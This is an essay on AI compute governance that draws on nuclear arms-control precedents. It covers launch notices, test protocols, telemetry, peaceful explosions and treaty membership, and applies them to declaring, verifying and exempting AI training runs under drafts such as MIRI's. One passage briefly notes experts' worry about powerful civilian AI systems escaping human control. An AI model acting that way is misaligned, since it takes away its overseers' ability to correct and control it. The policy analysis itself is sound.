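A test missile can look like the start of an attack on radar. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce any missile launch that would go beyond their own territory toward the other country. A 1972 agreement added warnings to ships and aircraft, but a government could close an area of ocean without mentioning a missile. No agreement covered every long-range launch until May 1988, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988).

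The 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the date, the launch area and the area where the missile will land. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. For a launch from a submarine, the notice has to name only a quarter of an ocean or a particular sea, which keeps the submarine's position secret. It does not have to describe the missile or the purpose of the test.

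*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found no reported disruption to launch notices since the agreement began. Russia said it kept sending them after it stopped implementing New START in February 2023, and it warned the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. But it withheld other information. In June 2023 the United States complained that Russia was no longer reporting movements of its nuclear forces, according to NTI's *Measures for the Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Russian officials have reaffirmed their commitment to launch notices since New START expired.

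A government benefits from announcing its launches because it does not want a rival to mistake a test for an attack. An AI developer gets no similar protection from announcing a training run. The fact that launch notices have survived is therefore weak evidence that governments would keep sending notices of training runs when relations turned bad.

More ambitious plans failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their early-warning systems around the clock. A second agreement that year would have required notice before and after many more kinds of launch. Alberque and colleagues write that disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax stopped both.

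### The centres that passed on the messages

A launch notice is useful only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine missile, although Norway had announced the launch in advance.

The United States and the Soviet Union sent their launch notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the defence ministry. The centres were connected by a direct link and were meant for routine messages, unlike the hotline between the two leaders.

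By the end of 1988, the American and Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers had exchanged 1,800 messages, about six or seven a day, almost all concerning the INF Treaty. The American centre later served 13 agreements and exchanged information with more than 55 governments, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it told Moscow that the high alert of American forces was not directed at Russia. No treaty required that message, but because the centre exchanged messages daily, it had a tested line and trained staff ready to send it.

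An AI agreement between two powers could send notices of training runs through a similar channel. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in March 2026 would require the American centre to have Russian and Mandarin linguists on duty at all times, according to congress.wiki's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (2026). The bill concerns arms control and international security agreements in general.

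### Announcing a nuclear test

The 1974 threshold treaty was the first agreement in which the two governments promised to share data about their nuclear test programmes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Its 1990 protocol, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, set a long timetable.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| By 1 June of the previous year | Each side forecasts how many tests it will conduct above 35 kilotons and above 50 kilotons |
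| At least 200 days before a test | The testing side gives the date, place, depth and type of rock, and says whether the planned yield exceeds 35 or 50 kilotons |
| Within 20 days of that notice | The other side chooses which checks it will carry out |
| At least 120 days before | The testing side supplies the details needed for those checks, such as the geology and the width of the hole |
| At least 48 hours before | The testing side gives the planned time to the nearest second |
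| After the test | The testing side reports the actual time to a tenth of a second |

The testing side had to say only whether the planned yield was above each of two thresholds, not its exact size. From that, the other side knew which checks it could demand.

The protocol also covered changes of plan. If the testing side moved the test by more than one minute of latitude or longitude, or raised the planned yield from 50 kilotons or less to more than 50, the other side could choose its checks again. If it chose any, the test could not take place until at least 180 days after that side replied. Without this rule, a government could have announced a small test and enlarged it when it was too late for the other side to bring in equipment.

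A government could not avoid close-range measurement by keeping all its tests small. If it held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could still measure two of that year's largest tests at close range.

The side conducting a legal test kept full control of it. The other side could not forbid the test, and the testing side did not have to wait if the visitors' equipment broke.

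### What telemetry reveals

A missile usually cannot be examined after a test flight, so instruments on board measure its performance and radio the results to the ground. This telemetry covers the missile's speed, acceleration and altitude, and the behaviour of its engines, guidance system and warhead dispenser.

Some of this information helps to verify a treaty. Suppose that a dispenser releases a re-entry vehicle while its engine pushes with constant force. The remaining load is lighter, so it accelerates faster:

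**share of mass released = 1 − (acceleration before ÷ acceleration after)**

If the acceleration rises from 0.50 to 0.54 metres per second squared, the dispenser has released about 7.4 per cent of the mass. If the dispenser and its load weighed 2,000 kilograms before the release, the re-entry vehicle weighed about 148 kilograms. Real flights are more complicated, but analysts could use acceleration measurements in this way to learn both the number and the weight of the warheads.

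During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own listening stations to pick up telemetry from the other's missile tests. Encryption could make these signals useless, so SALT II barred either side from deliberately denying telemetry when this impeded verification but otherwise allowed encryption. The rule was hard to enforce because only the testing side knew what the encrypted signals contained. To prove that a missing measurement mattered, the other side might have had to reveal what its listening stations could pick up. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule.

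START I replaced this test of purpose with a broader duty. Each side had to broadcast unencrypted telemetry from nearly all flight tests, then give the other side recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The notice before each flight stated the radio frequencies and whether the test would use one of the few permitted exceptions, such as encryption or encapsulation (storing the missile's data in a capsule instead of broadcasting it).

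START I's counting rules relied on a missile's throw-weight and on how many re-entry vehicles it had carried in tests, so telemetry was needed as evidence of both.

New START instead counted loaded warheads, which inspectors could check at the base. It also dropped START I's limit on throw-weight, so telemetry was no longer essential. Russian negotiators had considered the old exchange lopsided because Russia was testing new missiles while the United States was not. The two sides agreed to exchange data from equal numbers of launches, at most five a year each, and each side chose which of its own launches to include. This protected secrets, but it also let a government leave out the flight its rival most wanted to see.

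### Declaring a training run

In a similar system for AI, the developer would declare a run, record it and hand over evidence, which inspectors would then check.

*Article IV* of MIRI's draft, in the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, covers the first step in detail. Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP starts, the country must give the international agency all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and let agency staff examine the training data under supervision, with protections against copying. The agency approves a set of small changes in advance, and the developer reports any it makes. This resembles the nuclear rule on changes, although code is easier to alter than the location of a bomb.

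The agency can also demand the finished model and checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities, the agency can order the developer to pause. These powers go well beyond the 1990 protocol, which let a rival measure a test but not stop it or inspect the weapon's design.

The website version treats 30 days of silence as approval, while the version by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The first rule protects developers from a slow agency, but an overloaded agency might let dangerous runs through. The website version reduces this risk by letting the agency extend its review as often as it needs, though countries can appeal against excessive delays. Requiring written approval ensures that no run is approved by default, but it gives the United States and China a veto each.

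The waiting time is also a problem. Underground nuclear tests took months to prepare, so giving notice 200 days ahead fitted their schedule. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed reaches 10²² FLOP in 42 minutes. A separate 30-day review of every such run would be impractical for a busy laboratory, so an agency would probably need to approve similar runs in groups. The website draft allows something like this for certain activities, such as medical technology, if two-thirds of the agency's council agrees.

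### Recording a run and checking the record

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do the remaining steps in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model built by the AI company DeepMind. His scheme works roughly as follows:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if any weight changes but does not reveal the weights.
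2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including its data, code, settings and saved checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose some chips and read their logs. The developer must show which declared run produced each fingerprint.
4. Inspectors start from one saved checkpoint, repeat the declared training up to a later one and see whether the weights match.

Without the chip logs, a developer could hand over an accurate transcript of one run and conceal another. The repeated segments make it harder to invent a false history for the logged weights. Shavit's scheme also requires governments to track chips from the factory, since inspectors cannot collect logs from chips they do not know about.

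Inspectors could divide the run into 1,000 equal segments and repeat 30 chosen at random, rather than repeat the whole run. The inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment if the developer had falsified 10 per cent of them, but only a 26 per cent chance if it had falsified 1 per cent. The check would use 3 per cent as much computation as the original run. For a run at MIRI's cap, that would cost about $42,000 at the prices used earlier.

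Repeating a segment exactly is difficult because thousands of chips may add the same numbers in different orders, which produces slightly different rounding errors. Inspectors must therefore accept small differences without leaving room for a developer to hide a different computation. They also need suitable chips and access to the developer's code and data.

In a later paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms for verifying a treaty. H100s already have counters that track FLOP, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to cheat. He cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if development took only 18 months, an agreement that began this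 work in October 2026 would have to rely on other evidence until 2032.

### Showing a run's size without its method

Most of that other evidence already exists in some form. Cloud companies record their customers' chip-hours for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, although they do not cover a developer's own data centre or combine one customer's use across several companies.

| Evidence | What it shows about size | What else it may reveal |
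|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The most computation the chips could have done | When and how heavily a developer uses its chips |
| Electricity use | A rough estimate | When the data centre is busy |
| Counters on the chips | A close count, if nobody has altered them | Patterns in how the software uses the chips |
| Number of parameters and training tokens | A close count, if the figures are true | The size of the model and its training data |
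| Code, data and checkpoints | Enough to repeat parts of the run | The method and the model itself |

Chip-hours reveal the least about method, and they can be enough to show that a small developer stayed under a cap. At top speed with 8-bit numbers, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 140,000 H100-hours. The developer could report only that it used fewer H100-hours than that, much as the superpowers reported only whether a test would exceed 50 kilotons.

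Electricity is a less precise measure. If each H100 uses about one kilowatt, including cooling, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent of top speed takes roughly 700 megawatt-hours. But a less efficient run would use more electricity for the same computation, and a meter reading doesn't show whether the electricity went to training or inference. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would produce false alarms.

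A company with millions of chip-hours would have to show how it had used them. According to Ansari, software that examines power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. An inspector might therefore still need detailed records of some runs, chosen after the developer has committed to its account of all of them. Under New START, the side testing a missile chose which flights to share data from, but that rule would be too weak here.

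Disclosing compute totals would probably harm a developer less than sharing telemetry harmed a missile designer, because a FLOP count contains no information about performance. Daley warns, though, that a series of totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Sharing code and checkpoints would do far more harm, because a rival that obtained a finished model's weights could run the model immediately, while a government that received telemetry still had to design and build its own missile. The other side's listening stations were also already picking up part of each missile's telemetry, but a well-guarded training run sends no such signal to outsiders.

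Inspectors could reduce this drawback by repeating segments of the training run inside the developer's data centre, on computers with no outside connection, and taking away only the verdict. Both sides would have to trust those computers. Until they do, it makes sense to start with chip-hours and ask for checkpoints only when the chip-hours leave serious doubt.

### Notices that the law already requires

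The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Developers plan how much computing they will use in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer must also assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to train.

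In October 2023 a US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones, and clusters with fast networks and speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes it as evidence that governments can administer such reports, but points out that neither the order nor the European law created an independent technical way to check the figures or confirm that developers had disclosed every run.

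These thresholds are also much higher than MIRI's. A run would have to be at least ten times MIRI's cap to require the European notice, so no run that MIRI's draft permits would require one. An AI treaty could build on the staff and procedures behind the current notices, but the notices would not supply the information it needs.

### Runs that nobody declares

A notice provides no evidence about training runs that a developer doesn't declare. Missile notices work despite this weakness because other governments can detect launches themselves, and an unannounced launch stands out. Governments can discover even launches that a notice agreement doesn't cover. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile of a type not covered by its notice agreement with Pakistan. The missile crashed in Pakistan, and India acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later, according to Alberque and colleagues.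 A secret training run would leave no such physical evidence in another country.

Declarations still give investigators claims to check. If a data centre used a million chip-hours and its owner declared training runs and customer work that needed only half of them, the owner would have to explain the rest. Inspectors can make this comparison only at data centres they know about, so training notices depend on finding and registering the chips first.

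MIRI's draft also makes it harder to excuse an undeclared run. Scher and colleagues define AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. The website version adds that a country that discovers a run above the cap must halt it and tell the agency. An honest government could use this rule to report a company that broke the law, but a government that ordered the run itself would have little reason to obey.

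## Peaceful explosions and exemptions for useful training runs

Under MIRI's draft, the purpose of an undeclared training run does not matter, but useful runs that developers declare can be exempted. Nuclear negotiators also had to decide whether to exempt useful explosions, because both superpowers once hoped to use them to dig canals and extract gas.

### Nuclear explosions as tools

The US Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare in 1957 to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 12 field experiments and 16 tests of special explosives before the project ended in 1977.

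A shallow underground explosion throws out rock and leaves a crater. Plowshare's planners wanted to use rows of these explosions to dig a sea-level replacement for the Panama Canal. A deeper explosion shatters the surrounding rock, which lets trapped gas flow towards a well. Three tests between 1967 and 1973 increased gas production, but they left tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the gas. The expected dose to the public was tiny, but Americans would not accept any radioactivity in a product they used. The method also needed hundreds of wells to be profitable.

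The Soviet programme was much larger, with 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988.

| Purpose | Soviet explosions |
|---|---|
| Mapping deep rock with seismic waves | 39 |
| Making underground storage cavities | 25 |
| Producing heavy elements | 13 |
| Increasing oil production | 12 |
| Digging reservoirs and a canal, and building dams | 10 |
| Increasing gas production | 9 |
| Putting out gas well fires | 5 |
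| Other | 9 |

### Why a peaceful purpose was hard to prove

The first Soviet explosion in the programme, in January 1965, had a yield of 140 kilotons and left a crater 408 metres wide in a dry riverbed. The crater became a reservoir, and farmers were still watering cattle from it when Nordyke wrote. But radioactive debris reached Japan, in apparent violation of the 1963 test ban. The US government thought the explosion was a weapons test that had accidentally leaked, and asked Moscow to explain it.

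Observers could not tell from the blast alone whether a nuclear explosion had a peaceful purpose. A peaceful device works like a weapon, so a state that sets one off also learns whether the design works. The same people often built both kinds of device. A leading weapons designer ran the Soviet programme for peaceful explosions, and a weapons laboratory adapted military explosives for it.

Each side had reasons to suspect the other. In 1958 a Soviet delegate called Plowshare a "cover" for continued weapons testing. In 1969 and 1970 the Soviet Union set off three explosions between the Caspian and Aral Seas, which it described as research on reservoirs. Newspapers later reported that the explosions were actually part of a search for a place to test megaton weapons. Nordyke calls these reports unconfirmed but finds them consistent with the history of Soviet testing. The Soviet list of peaceful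 explosions also includes an experiment on decoupling, which means muffling a blast by setting it off in a cavity.

### What the 1976 treaty did about it

The United States and the Soviet Union classified underground nuclear explosions by location, so they didn't have to judge an explosion's purpose from the blast. Under the protocol to the 1974 threshold treaty, reprinted by the Ford Library Museum, any underground explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test. Any underground explosion elsewhere came under the 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions. Both treaties limited a single explosion to 150 kilotons, so neither government could set off a bigger one by calling it peaceful.

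Canal digging needed another rule because it required several explosions at once. Nordyke describes a Soviet plan to dig 65 kilometres of canal with several hundred nuclear explosives. Engineers would have fired up to twenty at a time, with a combined yield of up to 3,000 kilotons. Distant seismometers would have recorded only the total, so a country could have hidden a 400-kiloton bomb among smaller ones. The treaty therefore capped a group's combined yield at 1,500 kilotons, half of what the canal planners wanted, and required on-site measurement of each explosion if the total exceeded 150 kilotons.

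The treaty also required each explosion to serve a peaceful application. An agreed statement excluded tests to develop the explosives themselves, and those tests had to take place at weapons test sites. Without this exclusion, a government could have done a lot of design work and called it peaceful. By Nordyke's count, 16 of Plowshare's 28 tests were for developing explosives.

For a group above 150 kilotons, the original protocol gave foreign observers detailed rights:

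- They could examine rock samples, watch crews put the explosives in place, and check that nearby buildings and equipment fitted the stated purpose.
- They could measure each explosion, but could not look inside the canister that held the device.
- Their government supplied two identical sets of instruments. The host chose which set the observers would use and could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion.
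- The host's staff took photographs with instant cameras that the observers supplied, and both sides received copies.

These rules let observers check an explosion's size and surroundings while keeping the device's design secret. They could see whether the site had a canal project, but not whether weapons designers had learned anything from the explosion.

According to the US government's 1976 account, the Soviet Union had never before allowed on-site observation on its territory under an arms control agreement. The 1990 protocol (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) extended inspections to any peaceful explosion planned above 35 kilotons. But the Soviet Union had ended its programme in 1989, and the treaty took effect in December 1990, so no peaceful explosion ever took place under these rules.

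### India's test and the complete ban

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out for them. India, which had not joined, set off its own device in 1974 and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosive".

Few governments found this reassuring. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the CIA then predicted ten more countries could acquire nuclear weapons. Countries that exported nuclear technology drew up a list of items that required IAEA safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They controlled access to materials and equipment, which was easier than judging what another country's explosion was for.

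India's test showed how much a state could hide behind a peaceful label when it didn't have to observe an agreed limit, give notice or accept observers. It is weaker evidence against the 1976 treaty, which required all three. But that treaty worked only because weapons tests below 150 kilotons were legal, so a peaceful explosion below the threshold taught designers little that they couldn't learn legally at a test site. Under a complete ban, a peaceful explosion would give them information they couldn't legally get any other way. In 1976 the US government still considered it an open question whether any system for peaceful explosions could be compatible with a complete ban.

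China asked for an exemption for peaceful explosions when governments negotiated the complete ban in the 1990s. The compromise was to ban them but allow a later review. Under the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an exemption would need several steps:

1. The treaty enters into force, and its members normally hold a review conference ten years later.
2. A member asks the conference to consider peaceful explosions, and the conference agrees by consensus that the treaty may permit them.
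3. The members draft an amendment that rules out any military benefit.
4. A majority votes for the amendment and nobody votes against it.
5. Every state that voted for the amendment ratifies it.

A single opponent could stop the process at the second or fourth step. The ten years have not started, because the treaty is still not in force. China got a procedure for requesting an exemption again, but the ban has none in the meantime.

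### Exemptions from a ceiling

Stock limits can include exemptions too. New START did not count bombers converted to carry only conventional weapons. SALT II left out the Soviet tanker aircraft that Moscow agreed to alter.

These exemptions depended on a physical change to the aircraft rather than a promise about its use. Inspectors or satellites could also check an aircraft again later, whereas observers of an explosion had to be there when it happened.

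A hospital's AI chip has no such physical difference from one used to train general models, and its owner could switch it to that use the same day, so exempting chips by their current use would be riskier than exempting converted bombers. MIRI's draft does not need such an exemption, because it lets a hospital own a large cluster in a declared, monitored facility.

### Who would grant an AI exemption

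Both versions of the draft list safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as possible exemptions, but they differ in who decides whether to grant one. An exemption may permit a training run above the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, under supervision. It may also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | Version led by the United States and China | Version on the website |
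|---|---|---|
| Who judges the activity safe? | The head of the agreement's technical body | The head of the international agency |
| What role does the council have? | Either the United States or China can veto the exemption | Two-thirds of the members must vote for it |
| How many members can block it? | One | Six of 15 |
| Is there an upper limit on exempt runs? | None stated | None stated |

The two-power version makes it easier for one government to block an exemption, but also for the two to agree not to veto each other's favourite projects. The website version requires ten votes, so such a deal would need more partners, but one suspicious great power could not block an exemption alone.

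The lack of an upper limit on exempt runs is a larger departure from the nuclear precedent. Peaceful explosions were exempt from the treaty on weapons tests, but the 1976 treaty still limited each one to 150 kilotons and left larger single explosions for later discussion. Under either version of MIRI's draft, an exempt run could be ten or a hundred times the cap if the officials in charge agreed.

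### Whether inspectors can check a model's purpose

Inspectors could learn more about an exempt training run than observers could about a peaceful explosion. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could see the code, data and finished model, whereas the nuclear rules kept the design of the device secret.

This access would help most with narrow models. Suppose a company trains a driving model with 10 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of camera footage. The run takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just over the cap. Inspectors could see that the footage shows roads and that the model outputs only steering and braking commands. They could also test whether it does anything else. The company might not need the exemption, since using a fifth less data would bring the run under the cap.

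A medical assistant is harder to classify. It needs a broad command of language and science to read patients' notes, follow research and answer doctors' questions. Its developer would probably train a general model on a large collection of text and add medical training at the end. For most of the run, inspectors would see the same code and data as for a general chatbot. They could confirm that the developer intended to sell the model to hospitals, but the model might still be able to write software or plan a cyberattack.

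A general AI model can be dangerous even if its developer has an honest purpose. Robichaud points out in Asterisk that separating military from peaceful use is not the main difficulty with AI, because safety experts also worry about powerful civilian systems escaping human control. MIRI is mostly concerned with this loss of control. A weapons designer had to misuse a peaceful explosion to gain from it, but a medical company could produce a dangerous general model while doing what it had promised. Exemptions should therefore depend on how narrow a model's abilities are rather than on the developer's purpose.

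Testing an existing model for safety is inference, which the training cap does not restrict. Evaluators need an exemption only if they have to train something, perhaps to find out whether further training can bring out harmful abilities. But if they train a larger model to see whether it is dangerous, they may create a dangerous model. Under the 1976 agreed statement, developing new explosives did not count as a peaceful application. An AI treaty could likewise exempt tests on existing models but not the training of a more capable model for study.

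### How much an exemption is worth

Peaceful nuclear explosions proved dispensable. By 1976 the United States had found no use for them that was both technically feasible and economically viable. The Soviet Union used them industrially for five purposes, then stopped them all as part of a moratorium meant to encourage a worldwide test ban. Oil and gas companies had other methods, and no large industry depended on nuclear explosives.

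Companies do large training runs mainly for civilian use, because they expect customers to pay for models that write, program and answer questions. A government that gave up these runs would lose improvements across much of its economy, far more than the few engineering projects lost by giving up peaceful explosions. The nuclear powers' willingness to abandon peaceful explosions is therefore poor evidence that they would accept an equally strict rule for AI.

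A treaty that blocks a valuable medical model posing little danger gives its opponents a sympathetic example, which is a good argument for narrow exemptions. An exemption can also give a developer a reason to accept closer inspection. In the 1976 treaty, the Soviet Union accepted the first on-site observers on its territory partly because it wanted to keep its peaceful explosions programme. A developer training a large driving model might similarly agree to constant monitoring, tests of each checkpoint, and a ban on later general training.

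The argument against any exemption also starts from demand. The Soviet Union carried out about five peaceful explosions a year, while a single cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete about 125 training runs a year at MIRI's cap. If general medical or business models qualified, nearly every large developer could describe its work as medical or commercial, and the exemption would cover most of what the cap was meant to stop. Companies and governments with a great deal to gain would also put pressure on officials. On MIRI's view of the stakes, even one serious mistake by those officials would be unacceptable.

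This objection is convincing for general models but much less so for narrow ones. A driving model that can only steer does not provide the broad abilities the cap is meant to limit, and inspectors can check that it is narrow. Each class of exempt model should still have its own FLOP limit, just as peaceful explosions had a yield limit, so that a mistaken exemption does not allow a run of unlimited size. For general models, negotiators would do better to argue openly about raising the cap than to let exemptions raise it case by case.

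## Who has to join

A cap binds only the states that accept it, so negotiators have to decide which states they need. The nuclear ceilings were agreements between two countries, while most of the test bans were open to every state.

### Why ceilings had two parties and test bans had many

The arsenal ceilings needed only the United States and the Soviet Union because those two countries owned nearly all the weapons. Even now, AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. If a third country had built another hundred warheads during the Cold War, the balance between the superpowers would hardly have changed. The superpowers could also agree to equal limits, as they did in SALT II.

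A nuclear test by any country can spread fallout across borders and give that country's rivals a reason to test as well. The 1974 threshold treaty had only two parties, but the bans of 1963 and 1996 were meant for every country.

The 1963 treaty took effect two months after it was signed because it needed only three ratifications, from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. It could therefore take effect without France and China, which stayed outside and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The Arms Control Association counts 50 French atmospheric tests and 23 Chinese ones. Only four of the French tests came before the treaty, and China first tested in 1964, so the two countries carried out 69 atmospheric tests after it.

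The treaty was still worth having without them because its three original members stopped testing in the atmosphere. Those three had carried out 455 of the 528 atmospheric tests on record.

### Forty-four ratifications

Under Article XIV, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it. These states all took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of them have not ratified it.

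| State | Position | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, not ratified | 1,030 |
| Russia | Ratified, but withdrew its ratification in 2023 | 715, as the Soviet Union |
| China | Signed, not ratified | 45 |
| North Korea | Not signed | 6 |
| India | Not signed | 3 |
| Pakistan | Not signed | 2 |
| Egypt | Signed, not ratified | 0 |
| Iran | Signed, not ratified | 0 |
| Israel | Signed, not ratified | None confirmed |

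These nine states have carried out 88 per cent of all nuclear tests. The rule assures each state that it won't be bound while a rival remains free to test, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. If each state had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only 41 per cent.

India opposed the draft treaty in 1996, so supporters took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. That vote could not bypass the ratifications that Article XIV requires. Supporters have held fourteen conferences since 1999 to encourage the missing ones, and the Arms Control Association, which wants the treaty in force, says these meetings have become "pro forma".

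The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its 187 signatories have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose, and India and Pakistan, which never signed, have observed their own moratoriums since 1998. But countries still lack the right to demand an on-site inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty open to all does not need such a demanding rule. It needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect, and it has been in force since 1997. An AI treaty could require ratification only by the few states without which a cap would be pointless and let the rest join later.

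### China outside the ceilings

No treaty has capped China's nuclear arsenal, which grew while New START limited those of the United States and Russia. American critics of the ceilings came to argue that the United States was accepting equality with Russia while China expanded its arsenal without limits. President Trump has called for "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China.

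It is hard to find a formula that the United States, Russia and China would all accept. A shared ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, as in New START, would let China more than double its force. A freeze at present levels would leave China with about an eighth as many warheads as each of the others. Halving all three stocks would preserve that ratio, leaving China with about 300 warheads and the others with 2,500 each. According to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China's position is that Washington and Moscow should make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits.

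The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The text they agreed on, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but no limits on arsenals. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, told AP that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

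China's absence from New START was a fair reason to want a wider treaty but a weaker reason to give up the existing one, since its end freed Russia from the treaty's limits without restraining China.

### Which pattern AI fits

AI currently looks more like arsenal ceilings than test bans. Scher and colleagues say most frontier development is centred in the United States and China, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the largest training runs.

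Other countries matter more for a cap on AI compute than they did for missile limits, because the United States and China do not make or hold all the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Chinese organisations also rent computing power in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this practice on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A cap that covered only chips on American and Chinese soil would miss these data centres.

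The number of states that matter would also grow. If training methods keep improving threefold each year, a country with fewer chips could match what the leader can do today after

**years of delay = log(leader's chips ÷ own chips) ÷ log(3)**

A country with a tenth of the leader's chips would need about two years, one with a hundredth about four, and one with a thousandth just over six. This assumes that the better methods reach every country, which they may not if companies keep them secret or an agreement restricts research.

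Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. No third country could have matched the superpowers' missile forces that quickly, which is why SALT and START could leave out other countries for decades. A compute agreement could begin with two states, as the ceilings did, but would soon need almost as many members as a test ban.

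### A council of two and a coalition of many

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues combines the two patterns by seeking worldwide membership but leaving control with an Executive Council of the United States and China. The council may add members or invite other countries to its discussions without a vote. It can amend the agreement by consensus, while other countries can only recommend changes.

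This arrangement avoids the problem with Article XIV because no minor power can hold up a decision. But it offers the other countries a poor deal, since they would accept inspections and limits that two foreign governments could later rewrite. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other strong states will join only if it suits their interests, and they leave the council's eventual membership to negotiation.

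Their answer to reluctant states is to make staying out costly:

- **AI chips.** Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members.
- **Other advanced chips.** Sales to non-members would need authorisation. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology as advanced, which would include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.
- **Rented computing.** Non-members could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, though Scher and colleagues say the coalition could ban this too.
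- **Pressure and force.** Members could use sanctions and visa bans against a state that was trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

The draft calls the last group of measures Protective Actions. A single member could take them on credible evidence without a prior vote, and the council would review them afterwards. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but the target might not have joined and so would not have made that promise.

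Trade restrictions have good precedents, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and they should be more effective for chips because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies. The precedents for force are less convincing. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but both countries belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unlike nuclear-armed India, Pakistan and Israel. Attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed state that had stayed outside the agreement could start a nuclear war, which arms control is meant to prevent.

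### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims the island as its own territory and would not accept it as an equal party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and IAEA inspectors visit its facilities under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and accept routine and challenge inspections.

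This solves the problem of legal status, but the MIRI draft would give China a good deal of power over Taiwan's main industry. The whole Executive Council must approve transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between members. If the same rule applied to Taiwan, China could stop TSMC from buying new machines. If Taiwan counted as a non-member, the default under the draft would be to refuse the sale. China has no comparable veto over Taiwan's nuclear power industry, so the precedent covers only legal status, the easier part of the problem. Taiwan would probably need a guaranteed right to replace its equipment.

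### Parity and the leader's bargain

Even a treaty between two countries has to leave both better off than continued competition would. By the time of SALT, each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, a condition strategists call mutual vulnerability. Another thousand warheads would therefore have added little security, so each side could agree not to build them.

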